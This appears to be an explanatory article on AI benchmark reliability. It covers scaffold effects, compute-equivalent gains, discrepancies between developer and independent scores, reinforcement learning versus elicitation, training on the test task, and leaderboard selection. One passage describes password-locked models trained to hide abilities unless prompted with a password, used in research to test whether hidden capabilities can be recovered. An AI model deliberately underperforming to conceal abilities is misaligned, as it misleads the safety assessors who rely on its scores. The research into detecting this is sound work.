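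The choice of model still appears to matter more than the choice of scaffold. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) used a form of item response theory to split the variation in ability on the same leaderboard. Most models appear there in only one scaffold, so their effects can't be separated, and Bulut therefore concentrated on 35 runs in which ten models and ten scaffolds overlapped. The model accounted for 81% of the variance, the scaffold for 14% and the pairing of the two for 5%. The intervals are wide, at 54% to 93% for the model and 2% to 39% for the scaffold. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the shares were 88%, 8% and 4% respectively.

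These shares depend on which models are in the sample. When the models range from weak to strong, differences between them will account for most of the variance, but a scaffold can easily determine which of two models of similar ability scores higher. A tester can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed bonus, because the same scaffold helps some models more than others. Bulut notes that the scaffold that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result, 53%, gave GPT-4o only 26%, though GPT-4o reached 38% to 39% with two other scaffolds.

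How often the ranking of models changes also varies by benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings of the same models agree across different scaffolds, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks models to reproduce published scientific results, but 0.15 (with a very wide margin of error) on a web-browsing benchmark.

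A model can get the same score in two scaffolds while solving different tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench in two scaffolds, and it solved 32 of 39 tasks (82.1%) in each. The results differed on 12 tasks, so each run must have solved six that the other missed, and together they solved 38 of the 39. Some of these differences would also appear between two runs of the same scaffold.

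### Gains measured in training compute

It is hard to compare ten extra points on a mathematics test with ten on a coding test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose developers train a model with an amount of computation C and then improve it with some technique. If a model without the technique would need C′ of training computation to reach the same score, then:

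compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

Toolformer, for example, was a fairly small language model that its makers had trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, although GPT-3's training took about 20 times as much computation. The gain on those benchmarks was therefore more than 20. These are some of the estimates:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost per answer | One-time cost, as a share of original training |
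|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | over 26 on one language benchmark, lower on others | 5 to 50 times | none |
| Reasoning step by step | over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times | none |
| Choosing among 100 answers with a trained checker | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 times | about 0.05% |
| Toolformer's tools | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | unchanged | about 0.1% |
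| An agent with memory and search | over 10 on a coding benchmark | about 80 times | none |

The table shows why elicitation can raise a model's score on a particular test as much as a new generation of models would. A technique that costs little or nothing to set up may improve the score as much as a training run several times as large. But the gain is usually narrower than the gain from more training, which tends to help with almost everything. A calculator, for example, helps with arithmetic.

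Davidson and colleagues took all their data from other researchers' papers, and they express little confidence in any single estimate. The gains can't be multiplied together because the techniques overlap. The estimates also come from models from 2020 to 2023. Today's leading models already reason at length and use tools, so their baseline scores include some of what used to count as gains from elicitation.

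### Why developers and independent testers get different scores

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 could solve more than 25% of FrontierMath, when no other model exceeded 2%. Epoch AI tested the released model the following April and got about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). The figures could both be accurate, because the tests differed in at least four ways.

One difference was the model itself. Candid.Technology quotes Wenda Zhou of OpenAI as saying that the company had optimized the released version for cost and speed. OpenAI had also attributed its own result to "aggressive test-time compute settings". Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, and that OpenAI tested on 180 problems while Epoch AI used 290. Nobody has published an experiment that separates these causes. BusinessGhana reports that OpenAI's December results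 also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's, but the higher score got the attention.

The gap was even wider for o3-mini, a smaller model. OpenAI reported 32% with a Python tool, while Epoch AI measured 11%. In the discussion of *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said OpenAI's results came from much longer reasoning than users could get. Computing time is therefore a likely cause of much of the difference.

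Mixing the two kinds of score can badly distort a trend. Someone who compares OpenAI's 25% for o3 with Epoch AI's October 2025 score of 29% for GPT-5 would see hardly any progress in ten months. Epoch AI's tests show a rise from about 10% for o3 to 29% for GPT-5. Part of that rise comes from the larger token budget, but GPT-5 scored 25% with the old budget.

Not every benchmark shows large discrepancies. Epoch AI compared developers' reported scores on GPQA with its own and found no statistically significant difference for any of the top models it checked. A scaffold can do little to help a model answer a short multiple-choice question. Discrepancies are greatest on long tasks with tools, where even the hardware can matter. Anthropic found that if a test strictly enforces its memory limit, a brief spike in memory use can end a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

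Readers often can't reconstruct the settings behind a score. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) tracked changes to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement on launch day and the day after. Claude Fable 5.1's reported score on the hardest FrontierMath problems went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. An OpenAI spokesperson said that most results vary by a few points with the exact version of the model, the scaffold and the run. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the technical document released with Astra didn't even give the number of questions in OpenAI's internal test of false statements.

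Publishing costs helps with part of the problem. After o3-preview, ARC Prize required every reported result to include its cost. Of o3-preview's runs, only the one that scored 75.7% qualified for the public leaderboard, which had a $10,000 limit. For someone choosing a model, the fairest comparison is at equal cost.

### Low scores in safety tests

Poor elicitation on an ordinary benchmark loses a developer some publicity, but in a safety test it can lead people to conclude that a model is unable to do something dangerous when the testers ran it badly. After release, users have months to find better prompts and scaffolds. If the developer publishes the model's weights, they can also train it further. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this extra training typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original run, and sometimes less than 0.01%, so many more people can afford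 it than can afford to train a leading model.

The purpose of a test affects which score is appropriate, as one of the scores that OpenAI changed in September 2026 shows. According to Forlini, the company first gave GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 5.5% on its internal version of ExploitBench, a computer security test, and later 11.5%. It then considered going back to the lower figure because the higher one came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. For a product comparison, 5.5% is reasonable. A safety assessor should care more about the 11.5%, since the model evidently has the ability and only a commercial setting limits it.

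METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems complete long tasks on their own, treats its published figures as reasonable lower bounds. Starace notes that METR spent two to three weeks of engineering time tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its main study and did less for the others. METR's *Guidelines for capability elicitation* (2024) ask testers to review failed runs and separate "spurious" failures, such as a refusal or a badly handled tool, from failures that show a real lack of ability. A model that keeps failing because it formats a command wrongly may still be able to do the task, so its low score is weak evidence that it is safe.

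The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, developed Inspect, an open-source program for running evaluations. Starace used it in the GAIA study to change the scaffold while keeping the tasks and scoring the same. The same approach works when testing for a dangerous ability. Low scores from several reasonable scaffolds deserve more confidence than a low score from one.

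Since testers can't try everything, Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", under which protective measures begin at a level of ability below the one considered dangerous. If a developer regards 60% on some test as dangerous and better scaffolds could plausibly add 20 points, it should act at 40%. Choosing the buffer's size is hard because Starace's results for a single benchmark ranged from a few points to 28, and future techniques may add more.

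Fine-tuning, a short period of further training, can reveal abilities that prompting misses. Testers train a copy of the model on a small number of good solutions and then test it on different tasks of the same kind. If a few dozen examples raise the score sharply, the model probably had most of the ability already, since so few examples are unlikely to have taught it. If the same rise requires thousands of examples, the training may have created the ability. An assessor worried about misuse should still take that ability into account, because other people could do the same training.

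Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested the method in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without it. A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to restore it fully, and sometimes restored abilities on other tasks. This is encouraging, but the researchers had hidden the abilities deliberately and knew what to look for. An assessor checking for an unknown ability may have no good demonstrations to train the model on, particularly if few people can do the task.

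## Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or brings out what is already there

A few demonstrations can restore a password-locked model's performance because the model already had the ability. When reinforcement learning doubles an ordinary model's score on a mathematics test, it is harder to tell what changed. The training may have taught the model to solve new problems, or it may have made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, and either change would raise the score.

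### How checked rewards change a model

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It often starts from a base model, which has been trained only to predict text. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and a program gives each attempt 1 point if the result is correct and 0 if it isn't. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. This training doesn't show the model example solutions or grade its reasoning.

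GRPO, a widely used algorithm of this kind, compares attempts at the same problem:

weight of an attempt = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one attempt in a group of eight is correct, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the correct attempt gets a weight of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, less than 1% of groups of eight will include a correct attempt for it to learn from.

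This kind of training suits mathematics and code because a program can easily check the answers. It can compare a number with the known answer, or run a set of software tests, as often as the developer likes. Benchmarks in these fields grade answers in much the same way, so the training rewards what the benchmarks measure. Essays and legal opinions can't be checked this way. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) tries to solve this problem by using the language model itself as the checker.

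### Comparing models over many attempts

Researchers try to separate the two explanations with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 2% of attempts and training raises that to 60%. Its pass@1 rises by 58 points, but its pass@256 was already 99.4%, so training only made the model succeed more often at a problem it could already solve. If the base model had failed all 256 attempts and the trained model had succeeded, pass@256 would have risen too, which would be much stronger evidence of a new ability.

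Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to versions trained with reinforcement learning. They used six benchmarks, with k up to 128 or 1,024. The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Tests on programming and on problems with images showed the same pattern.

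Yue and colleagues also followed Qwen2.5-7B through a training run on competition mathematics:

| Training steps | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 42.5% | 64.3% |

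On new problems, pass@1 nearly tripled while pass@256 fell by 5 points. After step 150, scores rose by 16 points on the training problems, compared with 3 points on new ones.

The evidence that training narrows what a model can solve is weaker than the evidence that it fails to widen it. Yue and colleagues tried six algorithms, and pass@256 on the new problems was between 67.0% and 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. Differences that small could easily be noise. A clearer decline appeared later in the training run.

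On AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics contest, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, instead raised the score at every k. This makes sense because the stronger model's solutions can contain methods that the weaker one would not have found.

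### Lucky answers and impractical ones

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. A high pass@k may therefore be partly due to luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read solutions by hand. Among the hardest AIME problems that the base model had solved, five out of six had at least one sound solution. Luck is also a less likely explanation for their programming results, because it's very hard to pass a set of software tests by guessing.

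*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu et al., 2025) applied a stricter rule on a larger scale, counting an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. It compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning, using a smaller language model to judge each attempt's reasoning several times. Under ordinary pass@k the base model caught up, as before, but under the stricter rule the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to k = 1,024. The 2025 result is better evidence because that contest took place after the base model's training data ended.

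The advantage was small on two easier benchmarks, where the base model soon produced sound solutions, and absent on Minerva. The judge had only 8 billion parameters and could be wrong, although Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand. If it tended to mark down the base model's less orderly writing, it would exaggerate the gap. The study shows that luck inflates pass@k on some hard tests, but it does not overturn the programming results.

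A more practical objection is that a solution which turns up once in thousands of attempts is of little use. At a success rate of one in 1,000, it takes 693 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success, and the user still has to recognize it. This doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, who use pass@k to look for a model's limits and say that it isn't meant to measure usefulness. For someone who asks once and can't check the answer, going from 10% to 28% is a real improvement, whatever its source.

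### When training does reach new problems

The runs in the table were short. ProRL, a 2025 experiment with much longer training, reported that a model trained with reinforcement learning could solve some problems that the base model failed even with extensive sampling. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL paper also acknowledged some loss at large k. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training a ProRL model with 1.5 billion parameters that had stopped improving after about 3,000 steps. The model began improving again when the number of attempts per problem was raised from 16 to 512. The rarity of correct answers may explain this. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of containing a correct answer, while a group of 512 has a 40% chance. Some apparent limits of reinforcement learning may therefore result only from too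 little search during training.

In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues found problems at the edge of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then ran reinforcement learning. Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary reinforcement learning. In 226 of the 538 cases where a base model had failed a problem, the trained version solved it, but in 38 other cases the trained version failed a problem the base model had solved. Because the teacher supplied outside information, these results aren't evidence that reinforcement learning alone can do the same.

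Results also varied widely between models around the −0.5 average. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's on AIME 2024 from 53.3% to 36.7%. Each contest has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, and these changes amount to five problems or more.

Two 2026 studies used artificial tasks, where the experimenters knew exactly what the base model had learned. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols one rule at a time. They gave it problems whose step-by-step solutions were too long for its 256-token limit. In 1,024 attempts, the base model solved 17.5% of the 80 test problems and none at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, the model reliably solved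 such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts that combined several rules in one step and reused them on later problems.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can build an ability the base model did not have in usable form. But the token limit created much of the difficulty, and the base model might have solved some of the problems with longer solutions if the limit had been higher. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar result with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on the task of simplifying logic circuits.

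Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested when reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine operations it already knows. Three small language models learned two operations on five-digit strings, moving the digits one place to the left and adding three to the first digit. They performed each operation almost perfectly, but never solved a test problem that required a sequence of both, even with 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning then produced no improvement in two of the models. The third reached 47.6% because it could already solve a few of the practice problems. According to its training logs, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 at least once before training.

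Showing the models 100 worked combinations before reinforcement learning made a large difference. Qwen3-1.7B, one of the two that had failed to improve, started at 6.4% on a single attempt and reached 45.2% after reinforcement learning. Its pass@64 rose from 18.0% to 48.2%. After 300 worked combinations, it started much higher, and most of the gain was in pass@1, as in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) had similarly found that reinforcement learning produced new combinations when the model had the component skills, but only amplified existing successes when the model had memorized the combined task without those skills.

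### Larger models and longer tasks

None of this settles what happens in the largest training runs. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gets somewhat closer, comparing 14 pairs of base and finished models with 3 to 35 billion parameters. The tasks, such as finding a product in a simulated web shop, require the model to use tools over many steps. With a simple scaffold, the base models often overtook the finished ones within 128 attempts, even though one would expect them to do badly because ordinary text contains few examples of this kind of work.

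Gemma-4-31B on the web-shop tasks is the clearest case:

| Result over 128 attempts | Base model | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Always succeeded | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Sometimes succeeded | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never succeeded | 12.4% | 44.0% |

Training had left the finished model able to solve a quarter of the tasks reliably, but with little or no chance of solving almost half. Smaller models had less ability to lose in training. The 31-billion-parameter base model overtook its finished version after about 3 attempts, but the 4-billion-parameter base model had not done so after 128.

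The comparison favors the base models because they had a scaffold designed to help them and the finished models ran with extended reasoning turned off in the main tests. The companies have also not fully disclosed how they trained the finished models, so reinforcement learning may not have caused all of the loss. A model with 35 billion parameters is still small, and outsiders can't repeat the test on the systems that set the top scores because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not release the base versions of their leading models.

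The order of training may matter as much as its scale. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to early versions of a 1-billion-parameter model. According to Qu's summary, applying it directly to these versions could raise both pass@1 and pass@k at higher k, while imitation training followed by reinforcement learning mostly improved pass@1.

Studies of models' internals have not resolved the disagreement. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) followed one model through 13 saved versions and found that its internal representations of reasoning errors stayed the same. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were undetectable early in training and clear by the end. The first result covers only arithmetic, and a new internal feature doesn't necessarily let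 a model solve new problems.

### Large gains from very little information

As with fine-tuning on a few examples, a large gain from very little training suggests that the model already had most of the ability. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on a single, carefully chosen mathematics problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology. Training on one mathematics problem can help a model use the chemistry it already knows, by teaching it to reason at length before answering, but it can't teach the model new chemistry.

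In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a case where reinforcement learning had raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This happened at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35% of it. The base model could evidently write most of each solution itself, but the substitutions are hard to dismiss as a matter of style, because a few good decisions about what to try next may be most of what separates a strong solver from a weak one.

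*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes a 2025 finding by Shao and colleagues that models such as Qwen2.5-Math improved substantially even when the rewards were random or incorrect. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested several reward schemes, including one that assigned rewards by coin toss and one that rewarded only wrong answers. It attributes unreliable results of this kind to contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the answers and the training helped it recall them.

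*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers another explanation, using data that its authors believe Qwen2.5-Math had not seen. Random rewards, combined with a rule that limits the size of each update, mainly change how widely the model spreads its probability over different continuations. Concentrating probability on the most likely answer affects the score much as majority voting does, so it helps only if that answer is usually right. In both explanations, the effect of training depends on what the base model had already learned, so a method that works on one model family may do nothing for another.

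### Where elicitation ends

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) proposes a distinction based on what a model can produce within a practical budget of attempts and search. Training elicits an ability if it makes the model more reliable at producing something it could already produce within that budget, and creates one if it brings something new within the budget. The definition needs a budget because a language model gives almost any text at least a tiny probability, so without a limit nearly every solution would count as already there.

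Their mathematics also shows why the boundary moves. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the base model. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for others, the ideal result of such training is:

odds of success after training = odds before × e^(1/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the multiplier is 100. If the base model solved a problem 2% of the time, the trained model solves it 67% of the time, and pass@256 barely changes. If the base model solved a problem once in 10,000 attempts, the trained model solves it about 1% of the time, and pass@256 rises from 2.5% to 92%. A researcher would call the first case elicitation and the second a new ability, although training applied the same multiplier to both. Real training only approximates this formula, and Yue and colleagues left the penalty out of their runs, but the example shows that a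 rise in pass@k can't prove that training created an ability the base model entirely lacked.

The scaffold also affects which tasks a base model appears able to solve. On one of the tool-use benchmarks, Oh and colleagues' simple scaffold raised the base models' average pass@32 from 15% to 49%. Without it, a tester would have judged many more of those tasks to be beyond the base models' ability, and credited later training with creating abilities that a better prompt and a more forgiving parser could bring out.

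Qu concludes that the general question of whether reinforcement learning creates abilities is badly posed, and this seems right. The question can be answered for a particular base model on particular problems, with a stated scaffold and number of attempts. In the small and medium-sized models that researchers can examine, ordinary training runs have mostly improved reliability. The clearest exceptions came where the model already had the parts of a solution and could occasionally combine them.

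## Training on the kind of task a benchmark contains

Developers also choose which tasks a model practices on, and that choice affects which scores rise. A developer that knows which benchmarks customers and journalists will look at can train a model on similar tasks without using any of the benchmarks' questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. They distinguish it from contamination and start from the premise that it is acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

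### Ways to prepare a model for a test

Some of these methods look like ordinary good practice. The developers of Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo added instruction data, such as questions paired with good answers, to the general text in the first stage of training. Stability AI rewrote some of StableLM 2's training text to look more like question answering. More subtly, Google and Meta used benchmark scores to decide how much of each kind of text to include when training Gemma and Llama 3. This can favor test-like documents even if nobody adds them on purpose, because a mixture that happens to contain more of them will tend to score higher, and the developer will keep it.

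*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) automates the selection. Its method ranks a sample of 10 million documents, less than 0.1% of the available pool, by their similarity to examples from chosen benchmarks. A classifier trained on those rankings then scores the whole pool, and the developer trains the model on the highest-scoring documents. Even the top-ranked documents had a similarity of about 0.5 to the nearest benchmark example, where a perfect match scores 1, so a search for copied questions would probably miss most of the effect of this selection.

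### Newer and older models at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the combined effect of such practices on 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They used MMLU, the four-option exam, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems that take several steps to solve. They compared models from before and after November 2023, because developers' technical reports began to mention these practices around then. They fitted this equation to the scores:

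A = α × max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r

- A is the model's accuracy on the benchmark.
- C is the computation used in pretraining, estimated as 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens.
- cₑ is the point on the log C scale where scores begin to rise above chance. Below it, the "max" term is zero.
- α is the gain in accuracy for each further unit of log C.
- N is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one.
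- θ is the average gap between newer and older models that used the same amount of computation.
- r is the score from random guessing, which is 25% on MMLU.

The gap θ was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave all 56 models the same extra training and tested them again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 problems from two public mathematics collections for GSM8K. The older models gained far more than the newer ones, and some rose from chance level by more than ten points. The gap shrank to about half a point on both benchmarks, too small to distinguish from zero.

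To check whether the settings for the extra training had favored the older models, the researchers gave each newer model the learning rate (which controls the size of each update) that produced its best MMLU score. The gap was still only half a point. Moving the cutoff to September 2023 or January 2024 also barely changed the conclusion.

### Recreating the gap

If training on the test task causes the gap between newer and older models, older models given that training should outscore the originals by a similar amount. Fine-tuned copies of older models did outscore the originals, by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. These differences are slightly larger than the gaps between newer and older models, perhaps because not every newer model had such training.

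The researchers also trained a classifier to tell newer models from older ones using only their training computation and score. It was right 65% of the time on MMLU and 74% on GSM8K. When the older models had been fine-tuned, its accuracy fell to about 52% on both benchmarks, barely better than chance.

A second experiment changed the format of the questions. ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, normally use a "cloze" format, in which the model doesn't see the options and its answer is whichever option it rates as the most likely continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead in this format. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's style, with lettered options to choose from, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC Challenge and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Putting MMLU into the cloze format cut newer models' lead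 from about 7 points to less than 1.

This is strong evidence about MMLU, because a question requires the same facts in both formats. The newer models were mostly better at multiple-choice tests and did not necessarily know more. Leaked questions are also unlikely to be the main cause, since a model that had memorized the answers should have had some advantage in either format.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because practice on 600,000 mathematics problems probably teaches some mathematics as well as the expected style of answer. The fact that older models could catch up through practice doesn't make the newer models' lead superficial, since the newer models may have learned something useful earlier.

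The researchers repeated the analysis on five newer benchmarks. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, had adopted them for its public leaderboard in 2024, partly because it suspected contamination in the old ones.

| Benchmark | Gap at equal compute (points) | Gap after the same fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 3.6 | 2.4 |
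| BBH, a set of reasoning tasks | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MATH, hardest problems only | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The gaps on the newer benchmarks are small partly because those benchmarks were hard for all of these models. The gaps range from 10% to 15% of the difference between the best and worst models' scores, compared with 15% on MMLU and 25% on GSM8K.

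GPQA's makers restrict access to its questions to prevent leaks. Newer models still scored higher on it than older ones, but the gap disappeared after the models trained on unrelated multiple-choice questions. Keeping questions secret therefore does little to stop developers from training models on the kind of task a benchmark contains.

Most of the gap remained on MMLU-Pro and the hardest MATH problems. The practice material may have been a poor match for MMLU-Pro, since most of its questions had four options and MMLU-Pro's have ten. When the researchers removed six wrong options from each MMLU-Pro question, the gap fell from 4.9 points before fine-tuning to 1.6 after it and was no longer statistically significant. Some of the remaining gap on these two tests could still be a real improvement.

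### Why scores leave the bottom earlier

Training on the test task also lets scores begin to rise with less pretraining. Without it, the older models stayed near chance on MMLU until pretraining reached about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations. With 64,000 practice questions, their scores began to rise at 5.6 × 10²⁰ operations, about 23 times fewer. On GSM8K, 320,000 practice problems lowered the threshold by a factor of about 17.

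The curve also became smoother. A straight line relating MMLU accuracy to log C explained 63% of the variation between models before the practice and 95% afterward. Switching to the Brier score had not removed the bend, which agrees with what Du and colleagues found on the same benchmark. Smaller models evidently had some of the knowledge that MMLU tests but couldn't show it in a multiple-choice format. A sudden rise between two generations may therefore partly reflect when developers began to train for that format.

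### Gains the comparison does not count

All these gaps are between models trained with equal amounts of computation. Developers have also increased the size of their training runs, and α in the equation measures the benefit of that. After the same fine-tuning, larger runs still produced much better models, and computation and the small remaining gap together explained 99% of the variation in MMLU scores and 96% in GSM8K scores.

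Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the apparent progress in getting higher scores from the same amount of computation. They drew a curve through the best scores at each level of computation, once for the older models and once for all the models, and calculated the area between the curves. Fine-tuning reduced that area by a factor of six on MMLU and five on GSM8K.

Comparing models at equal training compute also leaves out the cost of using them. Llama 3 8B performed about as well as Llama 2 70B and took a similar amount of computation to train, but it has about a ninth as many parameters and is much cheaper to run. A user would call that progress, but the equation doesn't count it.

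The models also date from mid-2024 or earlier and have at most 70 billion parameters, and both MMLU and GSM8K are now too easy for leading models. The researchers did find a similar pattern in 36 models with instruction or chat training, where leads of 6.3 and 15.4 points fell to 0.1 and 2.7. But the study can't show how much of a rise on SWE-bench Verified or HLE in 2026 has the same cause.

### Giving every model the same preparation

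To correct for this, the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same task data before comparing them. This changed the models' ranking as well as the size of the gaps between their scores. Models moved an average of 7.7 places out of 56 on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU, and one model moved 21 places.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 fine-tuned versions. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Average agreement between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that, ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of model pairs before fine-tuning and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between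 the two mathematics benchmarks, which might be expected to agree anyway, it rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

A single underlying factor accounted for 70% of the variation in scores before fine-tuning and 86% after it, so much of what looks like a model's particular strengths may reflect the tasks it was trained on. Fine-tuning doesn't seem to have created this agreement between benchmarks artificially. Base models' ability to predict newly written text, measured before any fine-tuning, already correlated with their later benchmark rankings, with an average tau of 0.78.

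The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and rankings agree more easily when models differ so much in size. Leading models are much closer together, so their rankings might agree less. Zhang and colleagues also dropped six benchmarks on which fine-tuning behaved oddly, for example by failing to help more than a fifth of the models, which may make the method look more dependable than it is. For someone who plans to use a model as it comes, its ordinary score matters more than its potential after fine-tuning.

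Another difficulty is that scores can depend on the choice of practice data. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of several sources. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by more than 16 points with the source. Their alternative needs only one solved example. The model first practices on that example with reinforcement learning, then on the benchmark's own questions without seeing the answers. In this second stage, it earns a reward when its answer matches the majority answer among its own attempts.

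Versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning had published scores an average of 27 points higher than the base version's. The gap almost disappeared after all the models had the same preparation. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning were really gains in familiarity with the task.

That conclusion goes somewhat further than the experiment supports, because the preparation is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and may have given the base model the same improvement in reliability that the other versions already had. Qwen2.5-Math is also the family that improves even with random rewards, possibly because it had seen some of the answers. Wang and Heckel did check that models scored about as well on questions left out of the preparation, and they found a similar pattern in Llama models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned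 from a stronger model's solutions, did keep its lead after all the models had the same preparation, which fits the earlier evidence that distillation can teach new methods.

### Choosing the version that scores best

A developer can also raise its score without further training, by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied this on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that model i beats model j is:

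πᵢ ÷ (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Here π is a model's strength. The calculation assumes that each published score is a fair sample, and picking the highest of several breaks that assumption. Suppose a developer enters identical versions of a model and each score has a standard error of 10 points. On average, the better of two scores will be about 6 points too high, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high.

Singh and colleagues counted 27 private models from Meta and 10 from Google on the site in early 2025, shortly before the release of Llama 4. They also entered models of their own. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them.

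Access to data was also unequal. The researchers estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received under a third. This matters because users repeat prompts. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

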